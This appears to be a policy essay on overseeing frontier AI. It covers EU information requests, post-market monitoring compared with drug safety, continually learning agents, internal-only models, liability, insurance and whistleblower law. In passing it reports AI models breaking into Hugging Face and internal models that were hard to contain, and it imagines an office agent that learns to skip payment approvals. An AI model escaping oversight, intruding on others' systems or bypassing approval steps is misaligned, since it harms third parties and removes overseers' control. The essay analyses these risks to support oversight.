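The AI Office first used its enforcement powers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it received them. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, with additional questions about Article 55 for those whose models carry systemic risk. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents such providers in the EU.

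The European Commission asked some AI providers how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor the use of a model after its public release. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described the questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission did not ask every provider, because it had already been in close contact with some of them.

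The AI Office later sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests about the summer's break-ins by their models, after finding the documents both companies had volunteered insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews). According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

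Developers can monitor many of today's models partly by reading the intermediate steps they write out before answering. If a new design reasoned without producing words, people would have to judge the system by its actions alone. The code allows for this to some extent, since it calls for access to written reasoning only where it exists and requires companies to report if the reasoning becomes harder for people to read.

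The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by early December, although some press articles described an investigation. It told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Formal proceedings could start in December or January, about five months after the break-in at Hugging Face.

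So far, the AI Office has mostly asked companies what they know about their own models. It has stronger options, including testing the models itself, and can fine a company for refusing to answer. But in an open letter summarised by Uuk, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell point out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, for example on computing power and test results.

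### What monitoring has found in medicine

Medicine has much more experience with monitoring products after release. Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 new medicines that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010. For 71 of them, almost a third, a safety problem later led to a withdrawal, a prominent new warning or a public safety notice. For half of those 71, the first such action came more than four years after approval. Monitoring can therefore reveal many problems that testing before release missed, but it often takes years.

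For example, the FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in May 1999, after trials in which about 5,000 patients took it without any sign of extra heart attacks or strokes. In 2000 a larger trial found about four times as many heart attacks among patients on Vioxx as among those on an older painkiller, naproxen. Vioxx's manufacturer, Merck, suggested that naproxen had protected patients' hearts. The FDA added the finding to Vioxx's label in 2002, and sales continued.

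Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, when another trial showed that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks, strokes and similar events compared with a placebo. By then, more than 80 million people worldwide had taken it. David Graham of the FDA and colleagues later estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Merck had designed the trial to test whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the bowel, so it proved the harm partly by luck.

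Individual doctors had almost no chance of seeing the problem. In that last trial, the drug caused about 0.7 extra events for every 100 patients who took it for a year. A doctor with 20 patients on Vioxx would have seen one extra heart attack or stroke about every seven years, along with others that would have happened anyway. Researchers found the danger by comparing people who took the drug with similar people who did not.

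AI medical devices have a shorter record. Branden Lee and colleagues (2025) looked at 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024 and found 182 recalls involving 60 of them. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which is encouraging because drug withdrawals typically take longer. The most common reason for a recall was an error in diagnosis or measurement. Most of the recalled devices had no reported testing on patients, and some of these faults should have been found before anyone used the devices.

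We cannot conclude that the other 890 devices work well. Boris Babic and colleagues (2025) examined adverse event reports for more than 800 AI devices in the FDA's public database and found that the great majority concerned two products. The reporting system was designed for equipment that visibly breaks. If a program gets slightly worse at reading scans because the hospital has bought a new scanner, the staff may have no reason to file a report.

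The evidence from drugs and medical devices mostly concerns harm that happens to many people one at a time. Monitoring works there because data on the first people harmed can be used to protect others. To prevent a catastrophe that happens once, monitoring would have to detect the conditions that lead to it, such as a model's growing ability to break into networks.

### Systems that keep learning

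A Vioxx tablet sold in 2004 was chemically the same as one sold in 1999, so researchers could combine results from different years and hospitals. Copies of most of today's AI models are likewise the same between updates. If one copy fails a test, the provider has good reason to think the others would too, and can correct them all at once.

When an AI system keeps learning after release, testing one copy may reveal little about the others. Suppose a company sells an office agent that learns from each customer. The copy at a law firm has learned to draft contracts, while the copy at a small bank has learned that nobody objects when it skips an approval step.

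Checking a random sample of copies can miss dangerous ones if they are rare. If a fraction *p* of copies has become dangerous, a random sample of *n* will include at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A 95% chance of finding one requires checking about 3/*p* copies, which is about 300 if one in a hundred is dangerous and about 30,000 if one in ten thousand is. Drug trials with a few thousand patients miss rare side effects for the same reason. Check results also go out of date. If the company checks every copy once a month, a copy that becomes dangerous at a random moment will run for about two weeks on average before its next check.

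The provider also needs something to compare each copy with. Fixed limits are a more promising standard than the original version, because customers bought the system so that it would change. A provider could regularly check that every copy still asked for approval before making a payment and still refused to help with weapons. Airline pilots also change as they get older, and doctors examine them once or twice a year against a medical standard rather than the results of their first examination.

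A system that learns from everything it does may learn from the test, so the provider could test a snapshot of the copy and then delete the snapshot. Customers might still object, because a copy that has spent months working on a law firm's cases contains the firm's secrets. If the provider found a fault, restoring an earlier snapshot would also erase useful things the copy had learned since.

The EU's AI Act partly provides for systems that keep learning after release. Its definition of an AI system includes them, and providers of high-risk ones can describe the changes they expect in advance, so that those changes do not trigger a new assessment. The FDA has a similar arrangement for medical devices. This suits a scanner that adjusts itself to a hospital's equipment, but listing the expected changes would be much harder for a general-purpose agent, which is useful because it learns things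 that nobody planned.

The Code of Practice does not make clear when a company must assess the risks of a model that keeps learning after release. If a company deliberately changes a model, it must finish a new risk assessment before offering the changed version. If the model changes in some other way, the company has "a reasonable amount of time" after it finds out. A model that teaches itself something new could fall under either rule, because the company deliberately built it to learn but did not choose what it learned. If every such change counted as deliberate, the company would have to stop the model from learning until it had assessed the result. If none did, the new ability would be in use before anyone had examined it.

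Regular deadlines would avoid this problem, as they do in company-based rules. The code already lets companies schedule lighter tests by date. Its six-month interval between reports is long for a system that changes every day, but a regulator could shorten it without rewriting the rest of the rule.

### Models that never reach the market

In November 2026, the Axios article *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones that had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted training to stop. Employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI said new safety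 requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

Anthropic's point raises a serious problem for post-market monitoring. Under the Code of Practice, the duty to monitor starts when a company places a model on the market and ends when the company stops offering it. If a company decides a model is too dangerous to sell but keeps using it, the duty never starts, so the most worrying models could get the least monitoring of this kind.

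The act itself may reach further, with Article 55 covering even a frontier model that only the company's own staff use. A model can count as being on the market if its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system to use. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but the exception does not apply to models with systemic risk.

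The exemption for research and development before release also complicates incident reporting. An AI company's main internal use for a new model may well be AI research. An agent that writes code for its successor is arguably part of research and development, but it is also doing everyday work on the company's real computers, where it could cause damage.

The Commission may soon test how far the act reaches. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the summer's break-ins could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, although legal experts doubt that the act covers this.

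Whatever the answer, companies that signed the code have agreed to test models at chosen points during development, and to continue developing or using a model only if they judge the risk acceptable. Under the code, use includes a company's own use of its models. But before release, these duties do not include the wider search for evidence that the code requires as part of monitoring, including access for independent evaluators.

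California's SB 53 deals with internal use more directly. A large frontier developer must explain in its safety framework how it manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model escapes the company's oversight. It must also send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of this risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it reports to the state. These duties apply whether or not the model is sold, which makes them more robust than the code's. However, they apply only above the law's thresholds for computing power and revenue, and the summaries will contain little if the company has done little assessment.

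Monitoring should begin before an AI system goes on sale, as it does for drugs. A US company testing an experimental medicine must tell the FDA about serious and unexpected suspected side effects within 15 days, or 7 if they are fatal or life-threatening. This duty begins when people are first exposed to the danger, long before anyone can buy the drug. For AI, the equivalent moment would be when a system can first act on real computers or machines, including the developer's own.

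A rule that began there would have covered the agents that an OpenAI team saw reaching the internet in late May 2026, several weeks before they got into Hugging Face. It would also work for an agent trained in a simulated world or a system that never stops learning, since both have to be connected to something real before they can do much harm. But the company would still be checking itself unless outside evaluators had the same access to its internal models that the code gives them to released ones.

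## Liability for harm caused by AI

Monitoring mostly leaves a company to check itself. Liability involves people with the opposite interest, because those injured by an AI system can sue the company for compensation. These claims fall under tort law, which covers compensation for harm outside a contract. Compensation helps victims, and the prospect of paying it gives companies a reason to prevent accidents. Only that second effect can do much about catastrophic risk, since nobody can compensate a society for harm it cannot recover from.

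### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

Negligence means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. American judges sometimes decide what was reasonable with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in a 1947 case. Under the formula, a defendant is negligent if they skipped a precaution whose burden (B) was less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L. Suppose a $10,000 check would have removed a 1% chance of a $5 million accident. The expected loss was $50,000, so a company that skipped the check was negligent. *Unsettled Law* (2024) applies the formula to generative AI and points out that the reasonable precautions are unclear, because people use a general-purpose system for so many things.

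Under strict liability, a company has to pay for harm it causes even if it was careful. Courts apply this rule to unusual activities that remain dangerous even when done carefully. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil compares developing frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, and argues that courts should apply strict liability to it too.

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for injuries from a defective product, often without proof of negligence. The defect can be a fault in manufacture, an unsafe design or a missing warning. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* traces the American version to California Supreme Court justice Roger Traynor. In a 1944 case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle, he argued that mass production had made negligence too hard for consumers to prove, and that manufacturers, unlike consumers, could guard against the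 danger and insure against it. The court adopted his view in 1963.

All these claims begin with an injury, so they look architecture-agnostic. A patient who received a thousand times the right dose would have a claim whether the agent that ordered it was a language model or had learned in a simulated world. Liability also needs no threshold, so the 40-person firm that SB 53 does not cover could be sued from its first day, even if no official knew it existed. Legislatures do not have to update the standard of reasonable care, because judges and juries apply it afresh to each case.

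### Where the design of the system matters again

The victim still has to prove that the defendant caused the harm. In a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have foreseen the attack and had no duty to alert anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The maker of any AI system could make the same argument. Other difficulties depend on the architecture. An expert can rerun a model with fixed weights to see how it answers the same questions, but if a system has kept learning since the accident, the version that did the harm may no longer exist. If agents from ten companies cause harm by interacting, each company may be able to say truthfully that its own agent would have done no damage alone.

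*Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues for strict liability for the riskiest systems, partly because fault is hard to trace when many parties have contributed to a system. Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove carelessness, but they would still have to prove causation.

Defects are harder to identify in AI than in a power saw. In California, a plaintiff can prove a design defect by showing that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that the risks of its design outweighed the benefits. The second test depends partly on whether a safer design was feasible and what it would have cost. Nobody can identify the weights that made a chatbot encourage a suicide the way an engineer can identify a missing guard on a saw. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the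 head of Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that developers do not know precisely why generative AI makes the choices it does.

Plaintiffs have responded by criticising parts of the product outside the model, such as weak age checks or the failure to flag conversations about self-harm. A court can assess these without understanding how the model works. This approach would work less well for an agent whose dangerous behaviour came entirely from what it had learned. If it learned that behaviour after the sale, an American court would face a further problem, because product liability traditionally covers defects that existed when the product left the manufacturer.

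American courts also disagree about whether software is a product. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters and celebrities, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims go ahead because they concerned specific design features. National Law Review reports that OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in twelve cases that a California court coordinated in February 2026.

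Whether a court treats software as a product or a service matters less than it seems, because a plaintiff who loses the product argument can still sue for negligence. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a case about addictive social media, a California judge threw out the product claims, ruling that the platforms were services. SCOCAblog reports that in March 2026 the jury still found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing the platforms. The judge later refused to overturn the $6 million verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*.

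Finding a defendant can be impossible. A US appeals court dealt with part of this problem in August 2026, when it ruled that under federal hacking law a person does the "accessing", even if an AI agent carries it out. Techdirt notes that working out which person is the difficult part. In the earlier example of the accounting firm whose invoicing agent altered a customer's records, the customer could sue the firm that ran the agent. But if several hundred volunteers publish a model and disband, and a stranger uses it anonymously to release a computer worm, the victims would still have a right to compensation despite this change in how people build AI, but they would have nobody to sue.

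### European law and recent American cases

The EU has settled several of these questions by statute. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems that run in the cloud, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects.

The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, victims need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the manufacturer must then disprove it. In judging whether a product was defective, the court considers the product's ability to keep learning after release. The manufacturer stays responsible for defects that arise later if it still controls the product,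 for example through updates. These provisions would handle continual learning better than most laws written specifically for AI.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, or damage to private property and data. A company such as Hugging Face could not use it to recover the cost of a break-in. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity, so the volunteers would be exempt as well. A business that builds a free model into a product it sells is liable for the whole product.

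In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people and companies bring claims based on fault. Courts could have ordered providers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence, and would sometimes have presumed that a provider's fault caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Businesses harmed by AI must therefore rely on the national laws of the 27 member states.

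The United States has no comparable statute, although the draft SAFE AI Act in Congress has a liability clause. US law is developing through lawsuits instead. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 complaints filed against the company over two days in October. Eight came from state attorneys general, who mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children. They also cite the Hugging Face incident, and Iowa brings a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents. An attorney general can usually bring a consumer protection case without an injured client, so if the Iowa claim succeeds, companies could be held liable for reckless testing before it hurts anyone.

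### When liability works better than regulation

In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell set out four considerations for choosing between liability after harm and regulation before it:

1. If companies know more than officials about the risks and how to reduce them, liability works better, because it leaves the choice of precautions to the company.
2. If a company could not pay for the full harm, liability gives it too little reason to be careful.
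3. If the company might escape a lawsuit, perhaps because the harm appears years later or nobody can trace it, liability again deters too little.
4. Liability usually costs less to administer, since courts act only when somebody has been hurt, while inspectors have to check everyone.

For everyday harm from AI, these considerations mostly favour liability. The maker of an agent that orders medicines knows far more about it than a regulator does, can probably afford to compensate a few patients, and will find it hard to avoid their claims. After a paradigm shift, regulators would know even less about the new systems compared with their makers.

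Liability works less well for catastrophic risks, because no company could pay for the harm from a worldwide epidemic, and investigators might never prove which AI system had helped to cause it. Companies would still know more than officials, which is a reason to make them share what they know, but not to leave the decision to them. Shavell concluded that society should often use liability and regulation together.

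Scholars disagree about how much weight to give liability and regulation. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued in 2024 that tort law should mainly fill gaps until governments regulate frontier AI properly. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil replied that liability deals directly with the central problem that developers impose risks on other people without bearing the cost. He is right about what liability could do if every developer could pay, but most of the argument is about what happens when they can't.

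### Companies that cannot pay

A company is judgment-proof if it could not pay the full damages a court might award. Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion loss, and a $200 million precaution would cut that chance to 0.5%. The precaution reduces the expected loss by 0.5% × $1 trillion, or $5 billion, so society should want it. But a judgment-proof company can't lose more than it owns, so the precaution reduces its own expected loss by less than $5 billion.

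| Who is deciding | Most they could lose | Expected saving from the precaution | Worth $200 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $1 trillion | $5 billion | Yes |
| Firm with $100 billion | $100 billion | $500 million | Yes |
| Firm with $10 billion | $10 billion | $50 million | No |

Under Learned Hand's formula, the smaller firm would plainly be negligent, because the precaution costs $200 million and would prevent $5 billion in expected harm. The firm would still save money by skipping it, since the precaution pays for itself only if a firm has at least $40 billion. The larger firm also takes too little care, since it would reject a $1 billion precaution that was worth $5 billion to everyone else.

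Weil argues in the magazine Noema that if an AI system killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt the company that created it and exceed any plausible insurance. Beyond that point, the company has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm could get.

The largest AI developers are among the richest companies in the world, so the problem is less severe for now. A paradigm shift that made dangerous systems cheap to build would make it much worse, since a firm with $100 million could expect to save only $500,000 from the $200 million precaution.

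### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI is an example of a defendant with limited assets. Investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023. In early 2026 it agreed to settle five cases, including Megan Garcia's, and in October it filed for bankruptcy with assets of $50 million to $100 million, according to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reported that it owed more than $50 million.

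The lawsuits were only part of Character.AI's trouble. The company was losing $8–9 million a month by August and had spent $56.1 million on computing power in eight months, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which summarises 404 Media's report on the chief executive's statement to the court. In its filing, the company blamed high costs, along with possible liabilities from litigation and the attention of regulators.

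In December a buyer won Character.ai's app, brand and models at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, and Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence and some other assets, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Only $24.7 million of the larger bid was cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Nine verdicts the size of the one against Meta and YouTube would exceed the total from both deals, and other creditors have claims on the same money.

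Character.AI also asked the court to let it sell its assets "free and clear" of all claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The buyer in such a sale does not inherit the old debts and lawsuits, so people with claims must seek payment from the proceeds. Bankruptcy law allows this because buyers would otherwise pay much less. But it can weaken deterrence, because a dangerous business can continue under new owners after the company that caused the harm has run out of money.

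The families had an advantage because Garcia had also sued Google, which had hired Character.AI's founders and could pay far more than Character.AI. The victims of a small AI firm might not have such a wealthy defendant to sue.

### Punitive damages for risks that never came true

To address the judgment-proof problem, Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes making companies pay earlier, while they still can. Courts would award punitive damages when an AI system causes a modest accident that could have been an uninsurable disaster. Punitive damages are added to compensation for the harm, usually to punish outrageous conduct. Under Weil's proposal, they would reflect the risk the company had taken, even though the disaster did not happen.

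Suppose the firm with $10 billion also faces a 10% chance that its system will cause a $50 million accident of the same kind as the catastrophe, and the $200 million precaution would halve that chance too. If a court could take everything the firm owned after the small accident, the precaution would save the firm an expected $500 million (5% × $10 billion), so the firm would buy it. The threat of losing everything after the small accident gives the firm ten times as much incentive to take the precaution as the same threat after the catastrophe, because the small accident is ten times as likely.

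American courts could not easily make such an award today. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would meet the Constitution's guarantee of due process. For a $50 million accident, punitive damages of nine times the compensation would bring the total award to $500 million, and the precaution would save the firm only $25 million. Even with the $50 million the firm saves by making the catastrophe less likely, its savings fall well short of $200 million. In 2007 the court also ruled that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the case, but Weil wants to charge companies for a risk to almost everyone outside it. Legislation that set out the formula in advance might help, since the Supreme Court is partly concerned that defendants should know what penalty they face.

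Cristian Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, raises this constitutional problem in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024). He also doubts that courts could find many small accidents associated with uninsurable risks. Even if they could, each jury would make its own estimate of a catastrophe that had never happened, so companies would get a confusing signal about which precautions to take. Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject policy based on such estimates, would presumably object to any jury's estimate.

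Companies might also prevent the small accidents and leave the large risk alone. Suppose the firm in the example could buy a $20 million filter that stopped only the small accidents and saved it $1 billion in expected damages. The $200 million precaution would then again be worth only $50 million to the firm, so it would have no financial reason to take it. Society would face the same 1% chance of disaster, without the small accidents to warn it. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a post by Weil, acknowledges this danger. Weil proposes making the extra damages largest for accidents whose prevention would also do most to prevent the catastrophe. The principle is right, but a court would need to know how the two risks were connected, and that connection could change with the architecture.

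The proposal would do least about deliberate misuse, because a group building a biological weapon may not cause any smaller harm that someone could sue over before it attacks.

### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear precedent

Insurance can raise the amount a company has at stake. If the firm with $10 billion also had to carry $30 billion of cover, the precaution would cut its insurer's expected loss by $150 million. If the insurer passed this on in a lower premium, the firm would save $200 million in total, just enough to pay for the precaution. The firm would not choose to buy so much cover, because most of the benefit would go to its victims, so the law would have to require it.

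Insurance can also make a company careless, since somebody else pays for its accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer does enough to counter moral hazard, for example by inspecting the company, charging more for greater risk or refusing cover. He thinks this could work for frontier AI if the law required cover specifically for catastrophes and encouraged the few major developers to share one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual that they own together. A broad requirement to hold ordinary insurance would do much less. Trout's employers work in AI insurance, so he has a stake in the subject, although they did not pay for the study.

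Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, takes nuclear power as the model for AI liability. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each US reactor site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every reactor operator in the country contributes, up to about $160 million per reactor. The pool totals roughly $16 billion. Because each operator might have to pay for another's mistake, they have a reason to watch one another. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up its own body to inspect plants and compare their safety.

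Six large AI companies that each promised $5 billion could supply the $30 billion in the example. But the nuclear pool is much smaller than the cost of the worst accidents. The Japanese government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima disaster would cost about $190 billion. Operators owe nothing above the American limit, and Congress decides how to compensate the victims, so the public bears the largest losses.

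The United States also never relied on insurance alone to keep reactors safe. Operators need a federal licence, and inspectors can shut a plant down. The government also uses the licences to identify who must join the insurance pool. AI has no equivalent list of developers, so a law that made insurance compulsory would need its own rule about who had to buy it. Lawmakers might well base that rule on the computing power used in training. Weil's alternative is to scale the insurance requirement to a model's dangerous capabilities, according to an announcement of a talk he was to give (Harvard College, 2026), but someone would first have to measure those capabilities.

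A new architecture would also make insurance harder to price. Insurers base premiums on past accidents, and many of those records would concern systems unlike the ones they were insuring. Trout suggests that the government could insure the risks private insurers won't, and charge developers a fee based on how dangerous their systems are. He accepts that no government could pay for an existential catastrophe either.

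### Does liability make companies spend more on safety?

Most of the evidence comes from fields where accidents are common enough to count, and it is mixed. In 2020 Michelle Mello and colleagues reviewed 37 studies of medical malpractice and found that most showed no link between a greater risk of lawsuits and better care. Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black (2022), however, found that preventable harm to hospital patients rose after five US states capped malpractice damages. Doctors usually have insurance whose price depends little on their own record, which may explain why the threat of a lawsuit affects them unevenly.

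Road accidents provide evidence of both deterrence and moral hazard. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) found that traffic deaths rose in US states that limited drivers' liability for crashes, and also rose when compulsory insurance led more drivers to buy cover.

Evidence on punitive damages is less encouraging for Weil's proposal. Kip Viscusi (1998) compared US states that allowed punitive damages with the few that did not, and found no sign that the damages reduced chemical accidents or the other harms he measured. But none of those states used punitive damages the way Weil proposes, so the comparison does not test his formula.

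Large companies can avoid liability by leaving their most dangerous work to small ones with few assets to lose. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins (1990) estimated that attempts to avoid liability for long-term hazards increased the number of small companies in the United States by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. AI developers could use the same approach by giving a risky system to a thinly funded partner, unless courts also held the developer responsible.

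The best evidence for compulsory insurance concerns petrol stations. Owners of underground fuel tanks in the United States must show that they could pay for a leak. Many states ran public funds that charged every owner about the same, whatever the condition of the tanks. Michigan closed its fund to new claims in the 1990s, and owners had to buy private insurance, which cost more for older and riskier tanks. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White (2011) compared Michigan with neighbouring states and found that the change had reduced leaks by more than 20%. Insurers could check a tank's age and construction and had records of thousands of leaks, but they have no comparable information for an AI catastrophe.

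Evidence about how lawsuits affect AI companies' behavior is so far limited to a few cases. CNN reported that after families sued Character.AI, the company added links to mental health resources and stopped people under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued the company. Regulators and journalists were also pressing both companies, so it is hard to know how much the lawsuits contributed. The changes also addressed a kind of harm that had already injured people who could sue.

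## Protection for whistleblowers in AI companies

People injured by an AI system can sue only after the injury, but employees may see the danger months earlier. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported that, months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could be released on time.

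A whistleblower is someone who reports wrongdoing or danger that they learned about through their work. Whistleblower laws mainly forbid employers from punishing people for making these reports.

No test of OpenAI's models could have given the same warning, because the problem was how the company ran its tests. A count of training operations can't show that managers skipped a check to meet a deadline or left a bad result out of a report. Employees can know these things about any AI system, including one that learned in a simulated world. A new architecture might make it harder for them to judge how dangerous a system was, but they would still know whether the company had done what it promised.

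### Who may report what, and to whom

Lawmakers have to decide which people and reports to protect, who may receive the reports, and what happens to an employer that retaliates. For catastrophic risk, the most important choice is which reports to protect. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026), Sayidali, Ganz and Koch point out that most state laws protect only reports of legal violations. Under such a law, an employee who reported that a new model could help someone build a biological weapon might be unprotected, because the company might not have broken any law.

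| | California's SB 53 | New York's general law | Proposed federal act | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents; all employees if they report a violation | Employees, former employees and contractors | Employees; the version in the defence bill adds contractors | Workers, contractors, volunteers, shareholders, job applicants and some relatives |
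| What | A catastrophic danger or a violation of law | A violation, or a "substantial and specific" danger to public health or safety | The same, plus dangers to national security | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act |
| To whom | Managers, certain colleagues, the attorney general, federal authorities | Managers and public bodies | Managers, federal agencies, Congress | The company, public authorities and, in some cases, the public |
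| Status in early December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | In force | Not passed | Covers AI Act breaches since August 2026 |

New York's whistleblower law depends least on how AI systems are built, because it covers all employers and doesn't mention AI. The state will rely on it to protect AI employees under the RAISE Act, according to the San Francisco Public Press. An engineer at the 40-person firm that stayed below California's computing threshold could therefore report a dangerous model with legal protection in New York. In California, SB 53's whistleblower chapter would not cover the firm, and the state's general law would protect the engineer only if the firm had broken some other law.

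Even at larger companies, employees may not know whether the California chapter applies to them. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, OpenAI and xAI were the only companies publicly known to have crossed the threshold as of January 2026.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. An employee who won a case under it could get their job back, with double back pay and compensation. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which was still before Congress in early December. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protection, note that federal law has used the "substantial and specific danger" standard for government employees for decades, and that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe.

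The EU directive covers only breaches of law, but the breadth of the AI Act's duties makes this less restrictive. For example, a company that ignores a serious danger from one of the most powerful models may be breaching Article 55. Staff can go public if the authorities do not act in time, normally within three months, or if the danger is imminent. The AI Office opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025. A researcher in San Francisco can use it, but European employment law would probably not protect them from being fired.

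### How California narrowed its protection

An early draft of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or officer. Between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before the final votes, legislators limited the protection for reporting catastrophic risk to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the removal of contractors among the changes made to satisfy opponents. Companies often hire contractors to attack their models in search of weaknesses, so the amendment excluded some of the people most likely to find a danger.

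Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies feared for their trade secrets. Gandhi thought that if too many people had protection, more would abuse it. But federal laws on aviation, cars and railways protect contractors, and those industries have trade secrets too.

SB 53 protects covered employees who speak up before harm occurs, and the newspaper was wrong to report otherwise. The statute, which FindLaw reproduces, protects a covered employee who has "reasonable cause to believe" that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. The employee does not have to prove that the harm will occur.

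The definition of catastrophic risk is a more serious problem. LawAI points out that a risk an employee expected to cause 49 deaths would fall below the threshold, and that the definition excludes cyberattacks directed by a human, however large. Someone who discovered that criminals could use a model to shut down hospitals might therefore have no protection unless the company had also broken a law.

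All employees can report violations of SB 53, which may be the most useful part of its whistleblower protections. Large developers must follow their own published safety frameworks, so any employee who sees the company break a commitment in its framework can report a violation. This works for any AI architecture, provided the framework contains worthwhile commitments.

An employee who sues needs to show only that a protected report contributed to their dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can also order temporary relief while the case continues. But the state fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is very little for a company with $500 million in revenue. It is less clear whether the employee could recover damages. LawAI expects that they could, while Tech Policy Press' *California's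 New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* warns that the law's lack of compensatory and punitive damages will lead to further litigation.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who was leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. His refusal put at risk nearly $2 million of shares he had already earned, according to Sayidali and colleagues. William Saunders, another former employee, later told senators that people who signed could not reveal that they had. OpenAI dropped the terms after press coverage. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares and that he was embarrassed by the clause.

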